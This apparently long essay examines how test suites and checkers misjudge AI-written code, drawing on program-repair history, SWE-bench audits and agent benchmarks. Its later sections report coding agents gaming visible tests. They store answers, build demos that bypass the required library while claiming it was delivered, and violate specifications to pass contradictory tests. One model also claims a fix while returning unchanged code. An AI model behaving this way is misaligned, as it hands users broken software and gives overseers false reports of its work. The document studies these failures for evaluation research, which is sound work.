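The 7B model matched or beat the 32B model on all four benchmarks, while the 3B model fell short on two. This is compatible with the ceiling, which stops a weaker model from catching up only if the gap between the models is large enough or the tests are poor enough. Here the gap between the 7B and 32B models was small enough for eight attempts to close.

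Galanti and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, compressed to one bit per parameter. Compression made individual attempts less reliable, but two to four attempts were enough to match one attempt by the full version. With 50 attempts, the compressed model wrote at least one correct program for 72.3 percent of the BigCodeBench tasks, but the selection method submitted a correct one for only 63.4 percent. Weak selection caused this 8.9-point gap and smaller ones of 4.3 points on HumanEval+, 4.8 on MBPP+ and 0.5 on LiveCodeBench.

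In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tested the ceiling more directly by varying the filter from one that accepted everything to the full set of tests. They used Qwen3-8B on difficult LiveCodeBench problems. More attempts helped mainly when the filter was strong enough to reject wrong programs, as the formula predicts.

They then tried to raise p instead. For each problem, the model wrote easier practice problems, solved them and trained on the results. With no filter, this raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. But it made almost no difference on problems the model had originally solved in 10 percent of attempts or fewer, where a weak filter also does the most damage. These experiments all used fairly small models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

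## How often do real test suites accept wrong programs or reject right ones?

Researchers in automated program repair used generate-and-filter years before language models could write useful code, and their results give an early measure of how often real test suites accept wrong programs. A repair system starts with a program that fails at least one test and generates patches, which are small changes to the code, until one makes every test pass.

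### How GenProg searched for patches

GenProg, a prominent repair system, bred its patches in a way loosely modelled on evolution. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, described the 2012 version, which worked as follows:

1. GenProg ran the tests and recorded which statements each one executed. It mostly edited statements that only the failing tests reached. Statements that passing tests also reached got a tenth of the weight.
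2. It made a set of random patches. Each edit deleted a statement, replaced it or inserted another one before it. GenProg wrote no new code. It copied statements from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program that gets something wrong in one place often gets it right in another.
3. It scored each patch by the number of tests passed, with double weight for the tests that had failed at the start. To save time, it ran only a sample of the other tests.
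4. It took pairs of high-scoring patches, pooled their edits, dropped each edit with probability one half and made another random change. It repeated this until a patch passed the whole suite or time ran out.

This is Dawkins's cumulative selection, with passed tests in place of correct letters. Le Goues and colleagues tried it on 105 bugs in eight open-source C programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported repairing 55 of the bugs. The rented computing cost $403 in total, or $7.32 per repair.

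A patch can pass a test by breaking something else. In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a small web server that an attacker could crash by sending a request with a negative length. If the only test checks whether the server is still running after such a request, a server that ignores all requests passes. They therefore added a test that fetches a page. GenProg then found a length check elsewhere in the server and copied it to the right place, which fixed the bug.

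### What the passing patches did

Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined all 414 patches that GenProg had produced for the 55 bugs. Only 110 really passed the tests. Most of the others were accepted because of faults in the test scripts. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked that the program had exited without reporting an error, but not that the image was correct. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script counted as a success.

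Of the 110 patches that passed, five were correct, and those five fixed two bugs. The cost per bug was therefore about $200 instead of $7.32.

Of the 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting something. Often the only test that used a buggy feature was the one that exposed the bug, so a patch could pass the whole suite by removing the feature. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Patches for libtiff removed a badly written safety check, which reintroduced a vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

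Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two.

They also checked whether better tests would help. They repaired the scripts, added tests that caught the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced no patches.

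A stricter filter couldn't help because GenProg hardly ever generated a correct patch. Another repair system could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could produce only three of those patches. The test scores also guided GenProg poorly because most of the bugs had only one failing test. A patch that came closer to fixing such a bug scored no higher unless it passed that test.

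The same test suites had worked reasonably well for the human developers. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because people understand the program and are trying to fix it, so they don't need a test to stop them from deleting a feature.

### Harder tests for the same exercises

Language models are far more likely than GenProg to write something correct, but researchers at first judged them with very few tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and MBPP has three. In 2023, the EvalPlus project produced the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests by making many small changes to a set of seed inputs and running a reference solution on each new input to get the right answer. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), EvalPlus used 80 times as many tests, and pass rates fell by 15 percent.

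LiveCodeBench, a newer collection of contest problems, has many tests per problem, but they also accept some wrong programs. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed its hidden tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20 percent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 percent of those to hard ones. The accuracy ceiling predicts this higher rate on hard problems.

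Adding more tests of the same kind has limited value. The earlier calculations assumed independent tests, but tests from one generator tend to overlap, and what one of them misses the next is likely to miss too. Ma and colleagues estimate that n such tests are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests in which errors they catch. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.05, even a million tests are worth no more than 20 independent ones. If each test has a 10 percent chance of catching a particular error, the whole suite can't do better than 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. The formula is an approximation, but when Ma and colleagues ran randomly generated tests on wrong solutions that people had submitted to programming contests, the share caught did level off below 100 percent.

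### Patches to real projects

Many changes to ordinary software, unlike contest problems, don't come with tests of what the programmer has to do. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took 212 changes that developers had made to eight open-source C projects, most of them bug fixes of a few lines. They gave three language models one attempt at each change, providing the original file and the developers' description of the change. They ran the project's own tests on the results where they could, and two doctoral students then checked every patch by hand.

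GPT-4o's patches passed the tests in 124 of the 157 cases that had a usable test suite. The students judged only 60 of its patches correct in the seven projects these cases came from, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches were wrong. On FFmpeg, all 56 testable patches passed, but the students accepted only 10 of the model's 75 patches, so at least 46 of the 56 were false positives.

Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the suite checks only that the old features still work. A patch that changes nothing passes such a suite. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for eight of the FFmpeg tasks. On a task from another project, it also claimed to have fixed the bug when it had returned the code unchanged.

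GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the success rates don't apply to the best models of 2026. A better model would write more correct patches, but these suites would still give the same results for a correct patch as for one that does nothing, because the gaps are in the projects' own tests.

Risky code can also pass tests if it gives the right answer on every test input. Chong and colleagues used a static analyzer, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, to check both the human-written and the model-written changes. It reported 64 unsafe conversions between data types in GPT-4o's code and 34 in the human code. But it reported fewer places where GPT-4o's code might use an empty pointer, 18 compared with 23 in the human code.

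### Requirements that functional tests leave out

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, may send back a patch even though it fixes the bug. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor added a feature by changing a public format, and a reviewer objected that this would break other people's programs. The contributor then used a new parameter instead. A functional test, which checks only whether the feature works, would have accepted either version.

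He and colleagues collected objections like this from real code reviews and used them to build 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task has a bug planted in working code, a functional test of the repair, a constraint in plain English and a separate test of the constraint. In one task, the program must raise an error when it meets a data type it can't handle, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. For every task they prepared one patch that passes only the functional test and another that passes both. The two patches show that a repair can pass the functional test while breaking the constraint, and that it is possible to satisfy both.

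Although the agents were told the constraint before they started, 221 of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests (34 percent) violated it. The last column of the table comes from a second set of runs, in which the agents saw only the bug report.

| Model | Patches that passed the functional tests | Share of these that broke the constraint | Same share when the agent wasn't told the constraint |
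|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 30% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 54% | 79% |

The three stronger models had the most trouble with constraints that required a fix to cover more than the reported case, or to release files and other resources properly. Of their fixes that passed the functional tests, only 46 to 63 percent met these constraints. GPT-5.4-mini also repaired fewer bugs when the constraint was stated, 62 percent compared with 72 percent, perhaps because the extra requirement led it away from a simple fix that worked. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

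The 34 percent shows that a patch can pass functional tests while breaking a requirement the agent was given in writing. It doesn't estimate how often maintainers would reject a passing patch, because every task was built to contain a constraint that a natural-looking fix can break. A language model built the tasks by transferring these constraints from one project to another.

When the agent hasn't been told the constraint, it is less clear whether the patch or the test is at fault. If a test rejects a patch because its error message doesn't name the data type, the rejection is correct when the specification requires the name. If the specification only requires an error, the test is too strict and the rejection is a false negative.

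### Tests that reject correct programs

Candidate B failed its tests because the test writer had stored only one of several valid answers. Contest problems often have this fault. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the collection itself lists as correct, and 35 of 122 problems had some solutions that failed. Some problems allowed several answers, but the tests accepted only one. In others, a program had created extra tests by altering existing ones. Some of the altered inputs broke the rules of the problem, such as a zero where the description promised a positive number, and correct programs can reasonably handle invalid inputs differently.

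Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, about 34 of the 300, had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program. Some of these tests occasionally failed the developers' own fixes. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The developers' fixes for these sort the items, so they always pass, but a candidate that doesn't sort them passes on some runs and fails on others.

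Flaky tests are more likely to let a wrong program through when there are many candidates, because each wrong one might pass by chance. If each wrong program passes one run in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88 percent. Requiring three passes in a row cuts each wrong program's chance to one in a thousand, but a correct program that passes nine runs in ten would then be rejected 27 percent of the time.

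A more common problem in SWE-bench is that the tests come from the same change that fixed the issue. The developers wrote them to confirm that one fix, so they may check details that the issue never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an issue in the web framework Django, where a form for choosing dates crashed if someone entered an enormous year. Any fix that stops the crash would satisfy the issue, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". The test therefore rejects a fix that returns whatever the user entered, even though the form already does this with other invalid dates.

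OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three people reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that had no major problems. Aggarwal and Hu report that in February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, not counting any problems among the other 362.

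SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, had similar problems. OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated review flagged 27.4 percent as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1 percent. Overly strict tests were among the main causes.

### Measuring strictness

A wrong program that passes proves that a test suite is too weak. Proving that a suite rejects right programs takes more than a failing program, because that program may be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore imagined competent developers who each write a correct fix after reading the issue, without seeing the tests or the original fix, and asked whether all of those fixes would pass.

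Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered this question for each task, and a task was flagged only if both answered no. Among tasks that people had already assessed, the pair flagged 89 percent of those known to be too strict and 4 percent of those thought to be fine. The pair also flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23 percent) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35 percent).

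The 30 best agent entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 88 percent of the unflagged tasks but only 31 percent of the flagged ones. This gap is consistent with the flags, but flagged tasks might also be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests wherever they required something that the issue left open. Of the 2,186 patches they reran after failing the original tests, 61 percent passed the new ones.

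Some of those patches were probably wrong, since looser tests accept more patches, right or wrong. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one that the stricter test had covered. They therefore treat the 61 percent as an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were right.

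If all of them were right, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45. But SWE-bench Verified also accepts wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests for the benchmark rejected about 20 percent of the top 30 entries' patches that had passed the original tests.

In a rough calculation, the two errors partly cancel out. The solve rates above give an average top-30 entry about 373 solved tasks. Subtracting a fifth of them, about 75, and adding back 45 for patches that were judged too strictly leaves 343. The score drops from 75 to 69 percent, although about 120 of the 500 verdicts change. Both corrections are uncertain, and the stronger tests may themselves be too strict in places. Still, a benchmark's total can be nearly right while many of its individual verdicts are wrong, and a builder choosing a program depends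 on the individual verdicts.

### Mistakes in purpose-built checkers

Some projects can avoid old test suites by writing a new checker. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, did this for 23 large tasks. In ten, an agent had to get abandoned or damaged scientific software running again. In the other 13, it had to write an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a specification. The checkers, which were hidden from the agents, compared the results with established tools, certified values or reference programs.

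Liu and colleagues logged 28 defects in their own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model for the discrepancy. The false negatives had several causes:

- **Impossible targets:** The checker demanded more accuracy than the method in the specification could deliver. Liu and colleagues found four such cases by following the specification's method themselves and measuring the error.
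- **Missing information:** Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference. The reference had multiplied by a factor that the specification never defined.
- **A circular check:** For an industrial controller, the right answers came from a reference program that contained a timing mistake. Testing the checker on that same program couldn't reveal the mistake. Liu and colleagues noticed it only when three models produced identical logs that disagreed with the reference.

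Two of these came to light because several models gave the same unexpected answer. Anyone who has already generated many candidates can check for such agreement with little extra work. Agreement is a reason to investigate the test, but it doesn't prove the test wrong, because models can share a mistake. In one case, four candidates agreed on an answer that differed from the reference value, and the reference was right. The program that created the test had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring its area, but the part that graded the answers had not.

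One false positive came from a pass mark of 90 percent, which gave full marks for 12 correct circuits out of 13 even when the checker had proved the thirteenth wrong. The other, more serious, came from a fluid-dynamics task meant to test whether an agent could write a numerical solver for the equations of fluid flow. A 134-line program could get full marks without a solver. It filled in formulas printed in the specification and reported zero for a measure of its own error. The checker accepted that figure without recalculating it. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the task hadn't required them to, so Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about what the results showed.

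The ratio of 24 to two probably overstates how much more common false negatives are, because researchers have a reason to look for a mistake in the checker when a strong model fails a task, but usually not when a model passes.

### What each error does to generate-and-filter

When a wrong program passes the tests, a benchmark score comes out too high, but a builder who uses the tests as a filter ends up with a wrong program as the product. Someone who had installed GenProg's patches would have had a compression program that couldn't decompress files, and no failing test to warn them.

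False negatives mainly waste attempts. If only one in 50 correct fixes for the Django issue happens to return "0-0-0", the builder needs about 50 times as many attempts to get a correct fix accepted. If wrong fixes return it equally often, the test rejects the same fraction of correct and wrong fixes, and the share of accepted programs that are correct doesn't change.

An over-strict test lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct if wrong programs match its extra requirements more often than correct ones do. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, and the strict test rejects 98 percent of those but accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones, as a fair test would. The share of accepted programs that are correct then falls from 95 percent to 29 percent. No study here measures how often this happens. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes an over-strict test has guessed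 the missing detail, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered it from its training data. An agent that remembers part of the original fix can match the detail and still get the rest wrong.

Even when the accepted program is correct, it passed partly because it reproduces a quirk of the original code. The user of the Django form gets "0-0-0" because the original developer happened to write it that way. More attempts make this worse, because they make it more likely that some program will have the quirk and pass.

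Fixing a test that rejects right programs can easily make it accept wrong ones, and vice versa. Claude's relaxed test for an issue in the code checker pylint accepted any absolute file path that named pylint. Correct fixes passed, but so would a program that returned the meaningless path "/tmp/pylint".

Another option is to add the missing requirement to the specification instead of changing the test. In SWE-Gate, doing this increased the share of GPT-5.5's working patches that also met the requirement, from 55 to 70 percent. It helps only with requirements that somebody has thought to write down.

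## What happens when the builder can see the tests?

In generate-and-filter, machines finish each candidate program before the tests accept or reject it. A coding agent usually reruns the tests after each change, often dozens of times, until they all pass. Each new version then depends on how earlier ones did on the same tests, and passing becomes the goal of the work instead of a check on it.

Even a filter that runs only once lets some wrong programs through. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran model-written tests on finished patches that nobody had revised to pass those tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed, but 50 of them (21.8 percent) failed the benchmark's hidden tests or broke something that used to work. With GPT-4o, 33.0 percent of the passing patches did. Any harm from revising patches to pass the tests would add to these rates.

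### The evaluation gap

Like Sion and April, researchers measure that harm by the evaluation gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. A program that passes all the visible tests and 80 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 20 points, while one that only stores the answers to the visible tests has a gap of about 100 points.

A gap can also appear because the hidden tests are harder, even if the builder has done nothing wrong. If both sets are random samples from the same pool, a program written without seeing either has an average gap of zero, so a consistent gap shows that the builder fitted the program to the visible tests. If the hidden tests cover situations that the visible ones don't, the gap combines the effects of fitting and harder tests.

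A gap of zero doesn't prove that the builder did the job either, since both sets may leave out the same requirement.

### A working demo and an unused library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to produce a reusable library for Angular, another framework. The original code served as the specification. Each agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

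The researchers used 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading to sort the rows. A library does nothing until a web page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page, which the agents also had to build. The agents could see only each test's name and whether it passed, not its code.

Each model did the task three times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 18 runs. Under the first set, the agents had no access to the tests. Under the second, they could run the tests, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third set dropped that warning and some other guidance. All 18 runs used the same task description, which asked for reusable parts and ruled out a single large demo.

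| Access to tests | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs where the demo bypassed the library or part of the library was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
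| Without warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, with between 33 and 74 behaviors wrong or missing. The researchers scored each library by writing a demo page for it. The agents had written small tests of their own, but these didn't try the table in a browser as a user would.

With the tests visible to the builder, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. Ma and colleagues then checked whether each run's demo used the library for four features, which were selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around by keyboard. This gave 48 cases. In 12 cases, the library contained code for the feature, but the demo used its own copy instead. In another eight, the library had no working code for the feature. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although its final message listed reusable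 table components among the finished work.

To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the function that changes a column's width with one that does nothing. The table still passed all 29 resizing tests, so the result did not depend on the library's code. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change cut the number of passes from 29 to 17. The researchers repeated this for all 12 cases of unused code, and the score never changed. In three cases where the demo did use the library, the score fell each time.

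More hidden tests of the same kind would probably have missed the problem, because the demos behaved correctly. A test that used the library in a second web page would have revealed it.

A similar check can show that a test passed for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django where a command to send waiting output immediately had no effect. A small model's patch sent output after every write but left the command broken. The official test passed because it checked only that output had been sent at some point. When Gao cleared the record of sent output after the write and then gave the command, the patch failed.

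The single GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a real library in about nine minutes and stopped. This suggests that working towards the tests caused the trouble, rather than just having access to them, though one run is weak evidence. The study covers one task with three runs per condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

The tests also helped in some ways. In four of its six runs with the tests, Claude passed all 222 and its demo used the library for all four features, which is better than any run without them. But even those four runs left out things the tests didn't cover. All three Claude runs without the tests included their own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library, and none of the six with the tests did.

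### Does the gap grow with the program?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between results on visible and hidden tests for 30 programs that agents had to build from scratch, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

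Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the program, but the largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size alone doesn't predict the gap on a particular program well.

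They attribute the growth to interactions between features. In one database, the code for each feature worked separately, but the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from a join. The database passed every visible test and 35 percent of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one extreme case, a "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests passed 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search dropped it because the fake scored higher on the visible tests.

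Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but part of it comes from the hidden tests being broader. Carlini's C compiler, built without any of these tests, still had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The median gap was 55 points for agents that built against the visible tests, so the broader hidden tests probably don't explain most of the gap on that task.

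Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps widened. In earlier experiments, the same researchers had agents try to speed up code for graphics chips. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the visible speed test but none when the code ran as part of a full training job rose from 26.4 percent after 10 rounds to 57.8 percent after 100.

### From 90 points to 9.9

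The largest gaps appear when the builder has very few examples. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents, which are programs that use a language model to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific PDFs. For the ten jobs that started from scratch, the builder had a written requirement and two visible cases. Six hidden cases then tested the finished program, including on requirements that the visible cases didn't cover. A language model scored each result from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, so the scores aren't pass rates.

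Eleven of the 50 runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them had stored the answers to its two visible cases. Selecting runs for high visible scores exaggerates the gap, because some of them were lucky. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt all ten jobs with one model and more running time. Across all of those runs, the average score was 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones.

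Overfitting was only one cause. Of the hidden runs that the researchers traced in the main experiment, 58 percent crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing usable. Five other tasks give a fairer comparison because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the builder had to improve an existing agent, and the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones.

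Removing the visible cases made the results worse, though. The PDF translators that Wang and colleagues tested scored zero on the hidden cases when there were no visible cases, and averaged 34.3 when there were two. Having four visible cases was no better than having two, and was worse on a second task, making slides.

### How large is the gap for the strongest models?

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on engineering tasks that take hours, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. On the 21 tasks where the gap could be measured, scores averaged 18 points higher on visible test cases than on hidden ones. The gap was 12 points after excluding two tasks that deliberately required results on new machines or regions. The models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points.

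Much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores depends on how the two sets of tests differ. It averaged 10.6 points on tasks where the sets were similar and 23.8 where they differed by design. On five of the nine tasks with similar sets, the gap was at most 3.1 points. Strong models can therefore work against visible tests for hours without much overfitting, at least when those tests are a fair sample of the hidden ones.

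Visible scores are also still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the best of eight attempts by visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from picking by hidden score. On software tasks, picking by visible score achieved only a third of the possible gain, because one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

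### What do agents do when a test contradicts the specification?

An agent that treats passing the tests as its goal may violate the specification to pass them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often this happens by changing tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that any program that passed must have violated the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and, if the tests were faulty, to stop and explain why.

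On GitHub issues from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54 percent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9 percent. These rates are for 2025 models on tasks that could be passed only by breaking the specification, so they don't estimate how often agents break it in ordinary work. But ordinary test suites also contain mistakes, as the audits of SWE-bench showed, and an agent that works around a mistaken test gives no warning that the test is wrong.

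Instructions made a large difference on the contest problems. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under strict ones that told it to stop and report faulty tests. Under the same strict instructions, o3 passed 33 percent of the time. On the GitHub issues, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Adding a formal way to hand the task back to a person lowered GPT-5's rate further, to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

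Repeated feedback had a small downside. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average pass rate from 80 to 83 percent on the original SWE-bench tasks, but also from 33 to 38 percent on the contradictory ones.

### Do some models overfit more than others?

In SpecBench, stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but other results don't show such a simple pattern. Most models in OWE-Bench had gaps of 10 to 22 points, while Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35. On two tasks that involved rebuilding machine parts from drawings or scans, it ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues suggest that training that rewards passing visible tests might be responsible, but they haven't tested this.

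In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write software that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person recited. Each agent repeatedly changed its code and kept the changes that lowered its error score on a visible set of recordings. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each of its three programs, mostly as answers to particular recordings. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, included no verse numbers this way and stopped earlier, with an error about ten times as high as Codex's.

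The researchers then made four changes at once: they kept some recordings hidden, told the agents so, removed the right answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped storing answers. Its average gap was still larger than Claude's, mainly because one of its three programs reported verses in a hidden recording that contained no recitation. The hidden set had only two such recordings, so this mistake counted heavily. The other two Codex programs also had larger gaps than any of Claude's, but their average error on the hidden recordings was lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.121 for Claude. Hidden scores are therefore a better basis than gaps for choosing between programs.

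### What does hiding the tests cost?

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut the scores of GPT-5 and the other models on the impossible tasks to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented some of the violations. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures how much tests contribute in a project that grows by successive requests. Leaving the tests for earlier requests visible raised the results of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests helped the agents avoid breaking old features and revealed names and conventions that later tests would assume.

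These drawbacks are a reason to show the builder some tests and keep others for the end. But the tests kept for the end stay hidden only if the builder learns little from their results. Suppose the builder may submit up to ten versions and stops at the first that passes every hidden test. A program counts as bad if it is wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs, and the hidden tests are a random sample of those inputs. The table uses the earlier formula to show how many hidden tests are needed to keep the chance of accepting a bad program below 5 percent.

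| What the builder learns after a failed submission | Hidden tests needed |
|---|---|
| Only that it failed | about 530 |
| How many tests it passed | about 8,400 |
| Which tests it passed | no number is enough |

A builder that learns only that it failed could have planned all ten versions in advance, so they count as ten candidates. If it learns how many of n tests it passed, each count could lead to a different next version, and there are about n^9 possible tenth versions. If it learns which tests it passed, there are up to 2^n possible second versions. Each extra test doubles that number but removes only 1 percent of the bad ones, so adding tests never provides the guarantee.

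This is a worst case, since real builders don't exploit every clue, and the program may still be good. But it shows why hiding the test code wasn't enough in *Building to the Test*, where Claude ran the tests between 35 and 114 times per run and saw which ones passed.

### Can the builder get feedback without seeing the tests?

One compromise is to show the builder a few failing examples and keep the rest hidden. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) does this for regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. After a failed attempt, the model receives up to two strings that its pattern wrongly rejected and up to two that it wrongly accepted. These show whether the pattern should be looser or stricter. The returned examples are no longer hidden, so the final check needs different ones.

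Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend showing the builder the input and the program's output but never the right answer. This makes answers harder to store when many outputs are possible. It doesn't help with a pattern that can only accept or reject, because knowing that one answer is wrong reveals the right one.

Feedback also can't repair a fault that no visible test exposes. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones. In one set, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, and five then failed the hidden tests.

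Telling the agent to check its work more carefully may not help either. Cole and colleagues extended finished runs on two tasks by an hour and told some of the agents to keep a change only if it scored better on the visible cases. Those agents left their work unchanged more often than the others did, but scored no better on the hidden cases.

New hidden tests can replace those the builder has learned about, and agents can now write many of the inputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) evaluated this approach on 41 recent contest problems, using 596 model-written programs that had passed the public examples. Inputs written by a Claude agent exposed more of the wrong programs than tests from five other sources did, whatever limit the researchers set on the number of inputs. Each new input still needs a correct expected output, so replacing the tests is easy only where there is already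 a reliable way to get those outputs.

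## Can the system that writes the program also write its tests?

Coding agents often write tests of their own as they work, and for many jobs nobody else has written any. If a program passes, this shows only that it matches its builder's idea of what it should do. Take a small specification for an online shop: "Delivery costs $5, but is free if the order comes to more than $50 after discounts." When one builder writes both the program and the tests, three things can go wrong:

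- **Shared misreading:** The builder overlooks "after discounts" and compares the full price with $50. The program then gives free delivery on a $60 order with a $20 discount, and the builder's test for that order has free delivery as its stored answer. The program passes, and more tests based on the same reading won't help.
- **Omission:** The builder understands the specification but writes "at least $50" in the code by mistake. The tests try orders of $30 and $80, so the program passes. One more test, for an order of exactly $50, would catch the error.
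- **Wrong answer:** The program is right, but the builder stores the wrong answer in a test. A $70 order with 30 percent off comes to $49, so delivery costs $5. If the builder miscalculates the total as $51 and stores free delivery as the answer, the correct program fails, and the builder may break it to make the test pass.

### How much does a second reader help?

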